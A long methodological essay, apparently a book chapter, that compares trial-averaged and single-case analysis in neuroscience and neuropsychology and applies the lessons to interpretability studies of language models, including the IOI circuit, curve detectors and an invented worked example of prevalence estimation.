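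In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) tested statistically whether firing rates ramp or step within a trial. They fitted two models to the individual-trial spikes of each of 40 LIP neurons whose average activity ramped. In the ramping model, the firing rate followed drift-diffusion up to a threshold. In the stepping model, it started at a neutral level and jumped once, up or down, at a random time. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6.

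Other results also favored the stepping model. Both models reproduced the average activity fairly well, but the stepping model better reproduced the variance between trials, which the ramping model fit worse than a flat line would have. The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than a simple count of spikes did, even though the researchers had fitted the model without using the monkey's choices. Latimer and colleagues cautioned that the population as a whole could still ramp if different neurons stepped at different times on the same trial. Testing this possibility, which became important later, would require recording many neurons at once.

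### Why the model comparison did not settle it

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) raised several objections to the study in a *Comment*. If a step marked the end of a decision, aligning trials to the monkey's response should reveal a sudden jump. In earlier experiments where monkeys could answer whenever they were ready, the activity on slow trials did not stay neutral until the end. And when monkeys judged a sequence of shapes, each a separate piece of evidence, LIP neurons changed their firing rate by varying amounts as the shapes appeared, which a neuron that can step only once could not do.

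They also thought the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could place its jump anywhere, whereas the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. The monkeys probably needed no more than about 300 milliseconds of evidence, but the trials lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. The monkeys could therefore have started weighing the evidence at different times on different trials, and a short ramp that starts at an unpredictable time looks a lot like a step.

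Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in their *Response to Comment* that these objections concerned extrapolations they had never asserted. That is a reasonable defence of their statistics, but it makes the finding less interesting. A model can fit better than a rival because it is closer to the truth or because the rival represents its own theory poorly.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a specific fault of the latter kind. In the ramping model, activity that rose to the threshold stayed there, but activity that fell could keep sinking towards zero. Real LIP neurons usually level off at a low but positive rate when the monkey chooses the other target. The ramping model was therefore penalized heavily for every spike late in such a trial, while the stepping model could set its lower level to match the neurons'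 rate.

They demonstrated this with simulated data. When they generated spikes from the original ramping model, the comparison correctly favoured ramps in all but one of the datasets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same ramps, it strongly favoured steps. The results from real neurons were consistent with this explanation. The comparison had favoured ramps for five of the nine neurons whose lower level was below 2 spikes per second, but for only four of the other 31.

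Latimer and colleagues had checked that their method could recognise ramps, but only on ramps generated by their own model, which couldn't produce the late spikes that caused the trouble. The reliability of such a check depends on the quality of the artificial data, and the same is true when researchers validate interpretability methods on small networks built for the purpose.

Marder's essay describes a more general unease about results that nobody can see in the raw data and that emerge only after complex analysis with built-in assumptions. Better models did not remove that difficulty here. Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking*, extended both kinds of model and found that a nonlinear ramp accounted for about as many neurons as steps did. For many neurons, though, the fitted ramps had such large random fluctuations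 that they were no longer clearly distinct from steps, since a rate that can go from low to high within a few dozen milliseconds fits either description.

### Recording many neurons during one decision

A new kind of probe changed the debate. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used it to record 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once in eight sessions with two monkeys. They could then combine many neurons on one trial instead of averaging one neuron over many trials.

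Combining neurons on a single trial is still averaging, but it removes a different kind of variation than averaging over trials does. Suppose 20 neurons each fire at about 20 spikes per second. In 50 milliseconds they produce about 20 spikes together, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, if their random spiking is independent. That is an error of 22 percent, compared with 100 percent for one neuron. Fluctuations that the neurons share on that trial remain, though averaging over trials would remove them.

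On single trials, the combined activity wandered up and down rather than ramping smoothly or jumping once, and the trials spread apart over time. On trials with little or no motion, the variance grew over the first 300 milliseconds, and the correlations between earlier and later moments closely matched the pattern diffusion predicts, after one adjustment for variance from other sources.

The wandering in the traces does not seem to come from how the researchers weighted the neurons. They designed one of their weightings to produce a ramp on each trial, but they fitted it to straight lines, which contain no wandering. They also got very similar traces from a standard statistical summary of the population and from a plain average of the neurons that respond to one of the targets, of which there were only about 20 per session.

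So averaging over trials had hidden the form of the process, and single neurons on single trials had been too noisy to reveal it. Researchers argued over the earlier data for years before recordings of many neurons on the same trial showed what the population was doing. Researchers studying a language model can measure it exactly on a single prompt, so they never have to average over prompts just to get a readable signal.

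The recordings don't fully settle the original question about single neurons. In *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) compare the population to a flock of birds, which can turn smoothly as a group even if individual birds move in other ways. They doubt that such differences between neurons would matter for behaviour, given what the population does. Zylberberg and Shadlen had argued in 2016 that the difference matters to anyone who wants to know the mechanism, even if both versions carry out the same computation. Both positions seem defensible, because the population signal is enough to explain the choice but not how the cells produce it.

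### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies of single decisions examined how individual neurons relate to the population. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) studied another brain area while two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares. Average activity varied a great deal between neurons. Some ramped, but most had more complicated patterns, which many researchers would take as evidence that the neurons were doing different things.

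The researchers separated two possible sources of this variety. They assumed that a hidden quantity x changes during each decision and that each neuron i converts it into a firing rate in its own way:

firing rate of neuron i at time t = fᵢ(x(t))

Suppose x climbs from 0 to 1. A neuron that fires more as x grows will ramp up, while a neuron that fires most when x is near 0.5 will rise and then fall. Their averages look different even though both neurons follow the same x. Genkin and colleagues used the spikes to estimate both the behaviour of x and each neuron's response to it, instead of choosing between a ramp and a step in advance.

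When they fitted each neuron separately, the estimated behaviour of x was similar across neurons, and the curves describing it had an average correlation of 0.86 in one monkey and 0.88 in the other. In nearly all of the neurons they could fit, x moved fairly smoothly towards the correct choice but had to cross a barrier to reach the wrong one. The averages varied because the neurons responded differently to x. Identical averages can come from different processes, and this result shows that very different averages can also come from a shared one. It doesn't settle whether LIP neurons step, because it concerns another area and another task.

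*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, September 2026) returned to LIP with a different task. In the standard experiment, one eye movement reports both what the monkey has decided and when it has finished deciding. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the same cells carry both pieces of information or two groups of cells always act together, however many neurons they record. In the new task, two monkeys learned to look at a neutral target as soon as they had decided, and to report the direction only later.

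They recorded 3,566 neurons over 31 sessions and looked for the combinations of neurons that best predicted each report. The two combinations were almost unrelated. Of the neurons that contributed to either, only 14 percent in one monkey and 27 percent in the other contributed to both, about the overlap expected if membership in the two groups were independent. The groups may still have influenced each other, because chance fluctuations in the signal for what the monkey would choose predicted later fluctuations in the signal for when it would stop. This link began 200 to 300 milliseconds after the dots appeared and grew stronger as the decision went on. Better probes made the signals visible on single trials, but distinguishing them required a task with two separate reports.

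## How neuropsychology and biology join cases to group data

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a man who could no longer speak fluently after a stroke but still understood speech. When the man died, Broca found damage in a region of the frontal lobe. He then studied the brains of eight more patients who had been unable to speak, and each had a similar injury on the left side. *Person, Population, Mechanism* gives this as an example of drawing conclusions about people in general from a series of cases, without population statistics.

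Cognitive neuropsychologists study people with brain damage, mainly to work out how healthy people read, speak or remember. Since the 1980s they have argued about whether to average patients' results, and much of that argument applies to averaging over prompts.

### The case against averaging patients

Alfonso Caramazza argued against averaging in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986), and again with Michael McCloskey in *The case for single-patient studies* (1988). The argument rests on four assumptions, which Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017) list in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*:

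- Functional modularity: the mind consists of components that do separate jobs.
- Anatomical modularity: local brain damage can impair one component and spare the others.
- Universality: healthy people all have roughly the same components, connected in the same way.
- Transparency: damage can impair or remove parts of this system but does not create new ones.

If universality holds, researchers can average results from healthy volunteers, because they all have the same system. A patient has that system with some parts missing, and the researcher has to infer which parts from the patient's performance on many tests. Two patients belong in the same average only if they have lost the same parts, and establishing that requires analysing each of them individually. McCloskey asked in 1993 what averaging would then add.

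Caramazza and Coltheart (2006), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*, calculated how rarely two patients would match. If a system has n components and m pathways between them, and damage can affect each one independently, then:

number of possible patterns of damage = 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ

Ten components and 15 pathways can be damaged in about 34 million combinations. If all were equally likely, the next patient would have a 1 in 34 million chance of matching the last one. But as Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito (2017) point out in *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption*, stroke damage follows the layout of the blood vessels, so some combinations must recur far more often than others.

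Even patients with the same diagnosis can have different damage. Researchers first attributed Broca's aphasia to damage to a single system that handles grammar in both understanding and constructing sentences. They then found some patients who had lost only the first ability and others who had lost only the second, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average patient would have moderate trouble with both abilities, just as the single-system theory predicts.

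Caramazza and Coltheart do accept that small group studies can be useful early on, when researchers know little about an ability.

### What one patient can refute

Universality also means that one patient can refute a theory about everyone. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), the philosopher Clark Glymour worked out when such a refutation is valid by treating each theory as a diagram of inputs, components and outputs.

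One of these diagrams has two inputs and two outputs. Suppose the inputs are hearing and reading words, and the outputs are saying and writing them. That makes four abilities, and in one theory all four use a single store of words. Now suppose a patient can repeat spoken words, read aloud and copy written words, but can't write down words they hear. The patient can repeat words, so their hearing and word store must work. They can also copy words, so the path from the store to writing must work. If the single-store theory were right, they would be able to take dictation, so this one patient refutes it.

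Glymour concluded that several of Caramazza's claims are essentially correct if universality holds, damage deletes whole parts, and researchers eventually observe every possible pattern of damage. Even then, researchers could not distinguish some theories, such as one with a single store and one with two stores that always work in sequence.

The conclusion changes if the word store is a neural network. Partial damage to a network can remove its most demanding ability and leave the rest intact. If dictation demands the most from the store, light damage to a single store would produce exactly this patient's symptoms. Glymour found that even simple theories become impossible to distinguish unless researchers know which abilities demand the most from each component.

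Double dissociations have the same weakness. Suppose that recognising ovals and recognising rectangles both require the same two components, but ovals are harder for the first component to process and rectangles are harder for the second. Light damage to the first component would remove only oval recognition, and light damage to the second would remove only rectangle recognition. The two abilities would look separate even though they use the same components.

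Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem by disabling a component completely. But other components may then take over, as the Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small. Fischer-Baum and Campana discuss a similar possibility, that people have a second, less efficient reading route in the right hemisphere and depend on it only after a stroke on the left. This would fit the transparency assumption, because the second route existed before the stroke. But a researcher who saw the patient reading could wrongly conclude that the damaged region had not been involved in reading.

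### Replies, and doubts about universality

Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989) replied in *The case against the case against group studies* that it is unproductive to argue over whether to study groups or single patients. They thought it more useful to ask how best to form abstractions that matter to a theory of the mind. One could add that single-patient studies also use averages. A score of 78 percent for naming pictures is an average over pictures, and the patient may fail on different pictures for different reasons.

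Robertson and colleagues (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology Is More Than Single-Case Studies*, went further and argued that group designs are the best way to study whether the mind is modular. They also argued that researchers should test for reorganisation after brain damage with several methods and different populations. The second argument is stronger because it is hard to tell from one patient's performance whether the transparency assumption holds.

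Bartolomeo and colleagues are more worried about universality. They cite Leonardo Botallo, an Italian surgeon who announced in 1564 that he had found a channel between the two sides of the heart. He wrote that it was large in calves, pigs and dogs, and a bit smaller in humans. The channel is a fetal structure that normally disappears by adulthood, and Botallo had generalised from a few abnormal hearts. He was wrong even though human hearts do share a common plan, so a single case can mislead even when universality is roughly true.

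Healthy brains also differ in ways that affect behaviour. Most people who try to mark the middle of a line put the mark slightly too far to the left. In one study that Bartolomeo and colleagues describe, people with a larger volume of a particular nerve tract in the right hemisphere made larger leftward errors. In the three participants who erred to the right, the tract was larger in the left hemisphere. The two groups may have had the same components in a different balance. That would be consistent with universality, which rules out only qualitative differences in how the mind works.

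### Many patients, the same tests

The main compromise between single-case and group studies is the case series, which Schwartz and Dell (2010) describe in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology*. Researchers give the same tests to a set of related patients, usually ten or more, and try to explain how and why the patients' results differ. In a conventional group study, researchers treat those differences as noise around the mean.

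Schwartz and Dell study the errors that people with aphasia make when naming pictures. A patient shown a cat may say "dog", which is an error of meaning, or say something that is not a word. Some patients make almost only errors of meaning, and others mostly produce non-words. In a series of 21 patients, those with mild impairments mostly made errors of meaning, while those with severe impairments produced many non-words. Much of the contrast could therefore come from different amounts of the same damage, even though it suggests two separate faults. Nobody could have seen this by studying one patient.

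A later series of 94 patients showed that severity was only part of the explanation. The researchers fitted a model of word production to each patient by adjusting the strength of two sets of connections, one between meanings and words and the other between words and sounds. The model fitted the large majority well, and the researchers then studied each of the remaining patients as a single case. Nine of these named pictures poorly, but almost all their errors were errors of meaning, a pattern the model can't easily produce. Further testing explained some of the nine cases, including several patients who also had trouble with the concepts themselves. Three remained unexplained, and they may count against one of the model's central assumptions.

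The value of this approach depends on what researchers do with the exceptions. Schwartz and Dell warn against stopping once a correlation is statistically significant. In another of their examples, 12 patients with spelling problems tended to repeat letters from earlier words, and those who made more errors of other kinds generally repeated more letters. One patient repeated far more letters than this trend predicted. He also repeated himself in naming, copying and memory tasks, which suggested a general problem with suppressing earlier responses, so his extra repetitions probably had a different cause from the group trend.

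Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of different methodologies in cognitive neuropsychology*, agree that single cases and case series are both valuable, but warn that the choice of patients limits what a series can show. One theory holds that trouble manipulating speech sounds makes people unable to read made-up words aloud. The two problems occurred together in a case series. But another patient, H.B., had severe trouble with speech sounds and could still read made-up words normally. The series could not have included anyone like H.B., because the researchers had chosen its patients for their reading problems.

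Researchers can easily make the same mistake with prompts. Franco and colleagues, for example, traced circuits only on IOI prompts that the model answered correctly. That is sensible for finding out how the model succeeds, but it can't show that the mechanism is enough to produce the right answer, because the sample excludes any prompt where the same mechanism operates but the model answers incorrectly.

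Patients' scores can also differ by chance. Nickels and colleagues cite a treatment study in which patients who had named none of the words beforehand scored anywhere from 13 to 88 percent afterwards. The differences in how well the treatment had worked for them were not statistically significant. The wide range of scores was therefore not enough to show that the treatment had worked better for some patients than for others, though it may have.

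A case series can also reveal a pattern that group means would hide. In *Advantages of the multiple case series approach*, people with high-functioning autism found different tasks difficult, but nearly all of those tasks relied heavily on executive functions, such as planning. The researchers therefore suggest looking for variable development of a system with several parts, rather than a single shared deficit. They doubt they could have reached this conclusion from differences between group means.

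### Why more data may not help

*Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data* (Medina and Fischer-Baum, 2017) defends the study of single patients against a newer alternative, Neurosynth, a system for combining brain-imaging studies. Neurosynth extracts keywords and active brain regions from more than 11,000 papers, so users can look up which regions tend to be active in studies that mention a term such as "working memory".

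Combining studies reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a confound that the studies share. Suppose that process X has no effect on a brain region, but every experiment on X also demands attention, which raises activity there by 2 units. If the random error in each study has a standard deviation of 5 units, the results would be:

| Studies combined | Expected estimate for X | Standard error | True effect of X |
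|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.22 | 0 |

The larger analysis produces the same wrong answer with more statistical confidence. Medina and Fischer-Baum also point out that "language" covers several processes, so averaging hundreds of language studies may reveal little about any one of them. They think single patients help because a patient's unexpected behaviour can force researchers to run new experiments and develop better theories. They don't reject large datasets but want researchers to start from a detailed theory of the processes being measured.

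### Estimating how many people show an effect

After testing each person separately, researchers can estimate how common an effect is, a method called prevalence inference. Its advocates developed it partly because a group mean can be consistent with an effect in very few people.

Brain-imaging researchers often train a classifier to tell from a person's brain activity which of two pictures the person is seeing. They repeat this for everyone in the study and test whether the mean accuracy is above 50 percent. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that a significant result shows only that at least one person's brain activity contains information about the picture. A person's measured accuracy can fall below 50 percent by chance, but their true accuracy can't, because brain activity can't contain less than no information. The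 true mean is therefore above 50 percent if even one person's true accuracy is. If 4 people out of 20 have a true accuracy of 75 percent and the other 16 are at 50, the mean is 55, which will be statistically significant with enough data.

The same applies to a probe's mean accuracy across several models, but not to the mean effect of patching, because positive and negative patching effects can cancel out.

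Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, start instead from the number of people who individually test positive. Suppose that a share P of the population has the effect, the test always detects it, and the test also comes out positive for a share a of the people without it. Then:

expected share testing positive = P + a × (1 − P)

If k of n people test positive, solving for P gives the estimate:

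P = (k/n − a) / (1 − a)

With 14 positives out of 20 and a false positive rate of 5 percent, the most likely prevalence is (0.70 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 68 percent. If every prevalence was equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian 95 percent interval runs from about 45 to 85 percent, so 20 people are enough to show that the effect is not rare, but not enough to show whether most people have it. *Walking modulates visual detection performance according to stride cycle phase* reports its results as a most likely prevalence with a 95 percent interval.

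The formula assumes that the test detects all real effects. If it detects only 80 percent of them, the denominator becomes 0.80 − 0.05 and the estimate rises to 87 percent. A prevalence estimated with a weak test is therefore best read as the share of people whose effect is large enough for that test to detect.

### Representative images and repeated measurements

Biologists often publish single cases, many of them photographs of one cell or tissue sample captioned "representative image". The Nature journals ask authors to state how many times they repeated such an experiment with similar results. Readers then learn whether the result recurred, but not how the authors chose the picture, which may just be the clearest one. In a 2007 guide to error bars in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, Geoff Cumming and two colleagues wrote that a representative experiment should have no error bars or p-values,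 because its sample size is one.

Tracey Weissgerber and colleagues argued in *PLOS Biology* in 2015 that graphs of group results from small studies should show every data point, because very different datasets can produce the same bar chart.

Authors also have to say what counts as one data point. The ARRIVE guidelines, a widely used checklist for reporting animal research, include an item for identifying the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing that researchers could have assigned to a different treatment independently of the others. If researchers inject a drug into three mice and measure 100 cells from each, the unit is the mouse, so there are three units. Treating the cells as 300 independent results is pseudoreplication, a term the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced in 1984.

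How much the extra cells add depends on how similar cells from the same mouse are:

effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here N is the total number of measurements, m is the number per animal, and r is the correlation between measurements from the same animal. If r is 0.2, the 300 cells provide as much information as about 14 independent ones, and if r is 1, they provide only as much as three.

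Prompts made from one template, like cells from one mouse, can't be assumed to be independent. The 100,000 prompts in the original IOI study came from fifteen templates. If results within a template had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), those prompts would provide about as much evidence as 75 independent ones for a claim about new templates, and adding more from the same fifteen would hardly help. For a claim about those fifteen templates alone, each prompt can count as a separate observation.

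### Prompts as patients

In one respect, Caramazza's objection to averaging is weaker for neural networks, because an interpretability researcher chooses which component to disable, whereas nobody knows exactly what a stroke has removed from a patient's mind. But the researcher doesn't know which mechanism the model uses on each prompt. Prompts that look alike may therefore have less in common than they seem to, much like patients who share a diagnosis of Broca's aphasia.

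Networks are much better suited to a case series than patients are:

| | Patients | Prompts in one network |
|---|---|---|
| What the damage removed | Researchers infer it from test results | Researchers choose it |
| The undamaged system | Researchers rarely tested it before the injury | Researchers can run it at any time |
| Repeating a test | The patient may tire, recover or have another stroke | The network gives the same result |
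| Studying one more case | Often takes months or years | Usually takes seconds |

A researcher can therefore run the same interventions on thousands of prompts, look for prompt properties that explain the differences, and examine the exceptions by hand. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did nearly this with GPT-2 small's failures on "the keys".

Researchers can also apply prevalence inference directly to deep neural networks, according to *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*. For prompts, the false positive rate could be how often an irrelevant intervention, such as patching along a random direction, passes the same test. If 14 of 20 prompts pass, the estimated prevalence is 68 percent when random directions pass 5 percent of the time, but 57 percent when they pass 30 percent of the time. More prompts are easy to add and would narrow the interval around the estimate. With 1,400 passes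 out of 2,000 independent prompts and a false positive rate of 5 percent, it would run from about 66 to 71 percent.

All of these prompts would still test only one model, just as a thousand tests of one patient concern one person. Neuropsychologists generalise from a single person by assuming universality. According to Fischer-Baum and Campana, the best support for this and the other assumptions is the success of the research that relies on them. Interpretability researchers have less reason to assume universality, since language models can differ in size, design and training data.

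The evidence on universality is mixed so far. Trott found one kind of attention head in varying locations, which is compatible with universality, just as two people can have the same mental component in slightly different places. Franco and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it, because IOI circuits split by name order in GPT-2 small and mostly by wording in Pythia-160M.

Researchers can test universality by treating each model as one case. If they draw five models at random from a stated population and all five show a mechanism, they can rule out a prevalence below about 55 percent with 95 percent confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. This assumes that the models are independent and that the test gives no false positives. Five Pythia models of different sizes would not be independent, because they share their training data and most of their design, more like five mice from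 the same litter.

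## A procedure for combining cases and statistics

A researcher can inspect cases to find a mechanism, count how often it operates, and then return to the cases it doesn't explain. The following IOI study, in which the model and all of the results are invented, illustrates one way to do this.

The researcher starts with 2,000 IOI sentences, half in ABBA order and half in BABA. The sentences are all worded differently so that the researcher can treat them as independent.

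### From a few prompts to a written claim

The researcher takes ten of the sentences and patches one attention head at a time. Patching has no clear effect on most of them, but on three, patching head 6.4 (layer 6, head 4) lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by more than 2 logits. In one of the three, the BABA sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", head 6.4 attends from "Mary" back to "John". The researcher guesses that this head marks "Mary" as the second name in a pair, and that later heads use the mark to choose "Mary".

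A guess made to fit three sentences will naturally fit those three. So before running anything else, the researcher writes down what to test:

- Claim: in BABA sentences, head 6.4 marks the right name as the second of a pair, and this raises its lead.
- Test: replace the head's activity at the second name with its activity at the same name in a sentence without a pair, such as "When poor old Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".
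- Threshold: the mechanism counts as operating if the lead falls by at least 1.
- Groups to compare: ABBA and BABA.
- Refutation: the test succeeds as often on ABBA sentences as on BABA ones, or as often with a randomly chosen head as with 6.4.

### Counting on fresh prompts

The researcher then draws 100 of the other 1,990 sentences at random, which happen to include 50 of each name order, and reports every effect:

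| Change in the right name's lead | Average change | ABBA sentences | BABA sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 2 or more | −2.6 | 0 | 15 |
| Fall of 1 to 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 9 |
| Fall of 0.5 to 1 | −0.7 | 1 | 4 |
| Less than 0.5 either way | 0.0 | 45 | 21 |
| Rise of 0.5 or more | +0.9 | 3 | 1 |

The mean effect is (15 × −2.6 + 10 × −1.5 + 5 × −0.7 + 4 × 0.9)/100, or −0.54. Only five of the 100 sentences had a fall of about that size.

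The mechanism operated in 25 sentences. To find out what this implies about all the sentences, the researcher calculates a 95 percent confidence interval. With p for the share in the sample and n for the number of sentences, the Wilson interval, which works well even for small samples, is:

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

For 25 out of 100, this gives (0.269 ± 0.087)/1.038, or roughly 18 to 34 percent. The mechanism therefore operates in a sizable minority of sentences. Randomly chosen heads passed the same test on 2 percent of sentences, and correcting for these false positives lowers the best estimate from 25 to 23 percent.

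The mechanism operated in 24 of the 50 BABA sentences (48 percent, with an interval from 35 to 61) and in only one of the 50 ABBA sentences. Both attempts to refute the claim failed, but head 6.4 matters in only about half of the sentences the claim covers.

### Choosing which cases to read

The researcher now wants to show readers a typical case. Choosing one by eye would favour the tidiest, so a rule makes the choice. The researcher traces a circuit for each of the 24 BABA sentences and measures the distance between every two circuits as 1 minus their Jaccard index. The representative case is the one with the smallest average distance to the others in its group. With just four circuits, the calculation might look like this:

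| | A | B | C | D | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | – | 0.70 |

Under this rule, B is the representative case. Franco and colleagues used the rule to choose the ABBA and BABA circuits they compared in GPT-2 small. Unlike an average of the four, B is a circuit traced on a real sentence. But a representative case can mislead if the group is badly chosen. If the model used one mechanism on half of the sentences and another on the rest, the representative case would show only one of them.

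The researcher therefore also reads a few randomly chosen sentences and the sentences that fit the claim worst. In three ABBA sentences, patching head 6.4 shifted the model toward the right name, because the head had marked "John", the second name but the wrong answer.

In the random draw, the researcher also notices that several of the BABA sentences where the mechanism did not operate have no "and" between the names, as in "John met Mary at the store". The researcher then checks all 50 BABA sentences and finds that the mechanism operated in 21 of the 27 with "and" and in 3 of the 23 without it.

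The researcher didn't define these groups in advance, so they draw 60 new BABA sentences of each kind. The mechanism operates in 42 of those with "and" (70 percent, with an interval from 57 to 80) and in 9 of those without (15 percent, from 8 to 26). The gap has shrunk from 65 percentage points to 55 but is still large. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a group because it looked striking.

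### Transfer, a second model and the rule of three

Head 6.4 rarely matters in ABBA sentences, but the rest of the mechanism could still be the same for both name orders. The researcher searches for a circuit on each order separately and tests each circuit on both. The BABA circuit recovers 88 percent of the model's lead on BABA sentences and 31 percent on ABBA sentences. The ABBA circuit recovers 85 percent on ABBA sentences and 27 percent on BABA sentences. Neither circuit transfers well, which suggests that the model handles the two orders at least partly differently.

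The researcher then tries another developer's model. Head 6.4 in that model may not do the same job, so the researcher uses the ten exploratory sentences to find the most similar head, then tests that head on 100 new sentences and finds that the mechanism operates in none of them.

Finding no cases in 100 draws is still compatible with a true share of up to about 3 percent. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the largest plausible share, which is close to 3/n (the "rule of three"). The mechanism is therefore rare or absent in the second model, at least in the form of a mark written by that one head.

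The rule works for failures too. If the first model names the right person in all of 300 fresh sentences, its failure rate is probably below 3/300, or 1 percent. This estimate applies only to sentences from the same source. In the original IOI study, adding one sentence about Mary raised GPT-2 small's failure rate from 0.7 to 23 percent.

The final claim is much narrower than the first guess. In one model, when the correct name comes second and follows "and", a mark from head 6.4 adds at least 1 to that name's lead in roughly 57 to 80 percent of sentences.

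### The curve detectors

Some of the best-known interpretability studies followed much of this sequence. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in one layer of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They split the statement that these neurons detect curves into four claims:

- The neurons respond to curves, not to something that tends to appear with curves.
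- They respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- They have no important second function.
- Together, they cover every orientation.

For one neuron, the researchers sampled images at random from every level of activity, including images that inhibited it. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of these by hand without seeing how active the neuron was. The images that excited it most were reliably curves. But strong activity was very rare, and clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55 percent of the neuron's total activity.

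That is a modest figure for a curve detector. The researchers went back to the images labelled as unrelated and mapped which parts had excited the neuron. Many of the images contained faint curves that the labelling had missed. So some of the other 45 percent came from labelling errors, which nobody could have learned from the percentage alone.

Natural images don't come with measurements of their curves, so the researchers also drew artificial curves and varied their angle and radius. Some of these drawings raised the neuron's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average. Very small changes to a drawing could also change the response a lot, which the researchers reported as a weakness.

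Later work has mostly upheld the finding that the network detects curves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) worked out the detection algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) repeated the test with artificial curves on features from a sparse autoencoder. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others covered orientations the neurons had missed.

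The original observation still holds, but the unit used to describe it has changed. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) looked for groups of directions instead of single ones, and found one group that was active for curves at every orientation. According to the paper, the network represents orientation as a position on a continuous loop, and each neuron or autoencoder feature covers only a slice of it. If so, there was never a natural way to count curve detectors.

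### The original IOI study and its later tests

Wang and colleagues also started with an example. They proposed that GPT-2 small handles the Mary and John sentence in three steps: list the names, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one left. They then traced the behaviour back from the output across many random sentences, inspected what the important heads attended to, and devised separate experiments to test what those heads do. They say they didn't have time to run some of the checks they wanted on the heads that detect repetition.

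Their search for missing parts is probably the most instructive step. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same set of heads K from both should leave them performing alike:

incompleteness = |logit difference of the circuit without K − logit difference of the model without K|

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether its circuit was complete by removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, then measuring the gap between their logit differences. The gap was always small when K was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads. When K was built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. Random sampling alone would have suggested that the circuit was complete.

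The average could also have led them to prefer a worse explanation. A simpler circuit, without the Backup Name Movers and some other heads, came within about 0.1 of the model's mean logit difference, while the full circuit was 0.46 away. But removing random sets of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

The choice of heads has held up well. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), an automated search found nine heads, all among the original 26. If the search had picked nine of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random, the chance that all nine would be among those 26 is about 1 in 18 million. But the search also relied on patching, so it could share some of the original study's biases.

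The three-step algorithm has held up less well. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sentences in which both names repeat, such as one that adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Removing every repeated name leaves no answer, so a circuit that follows the algorithm should fail. They ran 200 sentences of each kind:

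| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. Disabling the rest of the model also removes the paths that would let the repetition-detecting heads detect Mary's second appearance. They can still detect John's, so the circuit always suppresses "John". The full model detects both repetitions and is less confident in its answer.

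A search for new circuits on the new sentences turned up all of the original heads, along with some extra connections. So the list of heads generalised better than the explanation of what the heads do together. The original study also looked for a single circuit for both name orders, ABBA and BABA, and Franco and colleagues later found that a single circuit was too simple. Rai and colleagues got a similar result when they used an algorithm to group the prompts. It put most ABBA prompts in one group and most BABA prompts in another.

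Researchers now treat the circuit as the correct answer when testing search algorithms. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compares the heads found by six algorithms with those in the original circuit to check that the algorithms work. This is reasonable for catching programming errors but riskier as a test of accuracy, because an algorithm that found parts missing from the original circuit would score lower.

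### What researchers could be asked to report

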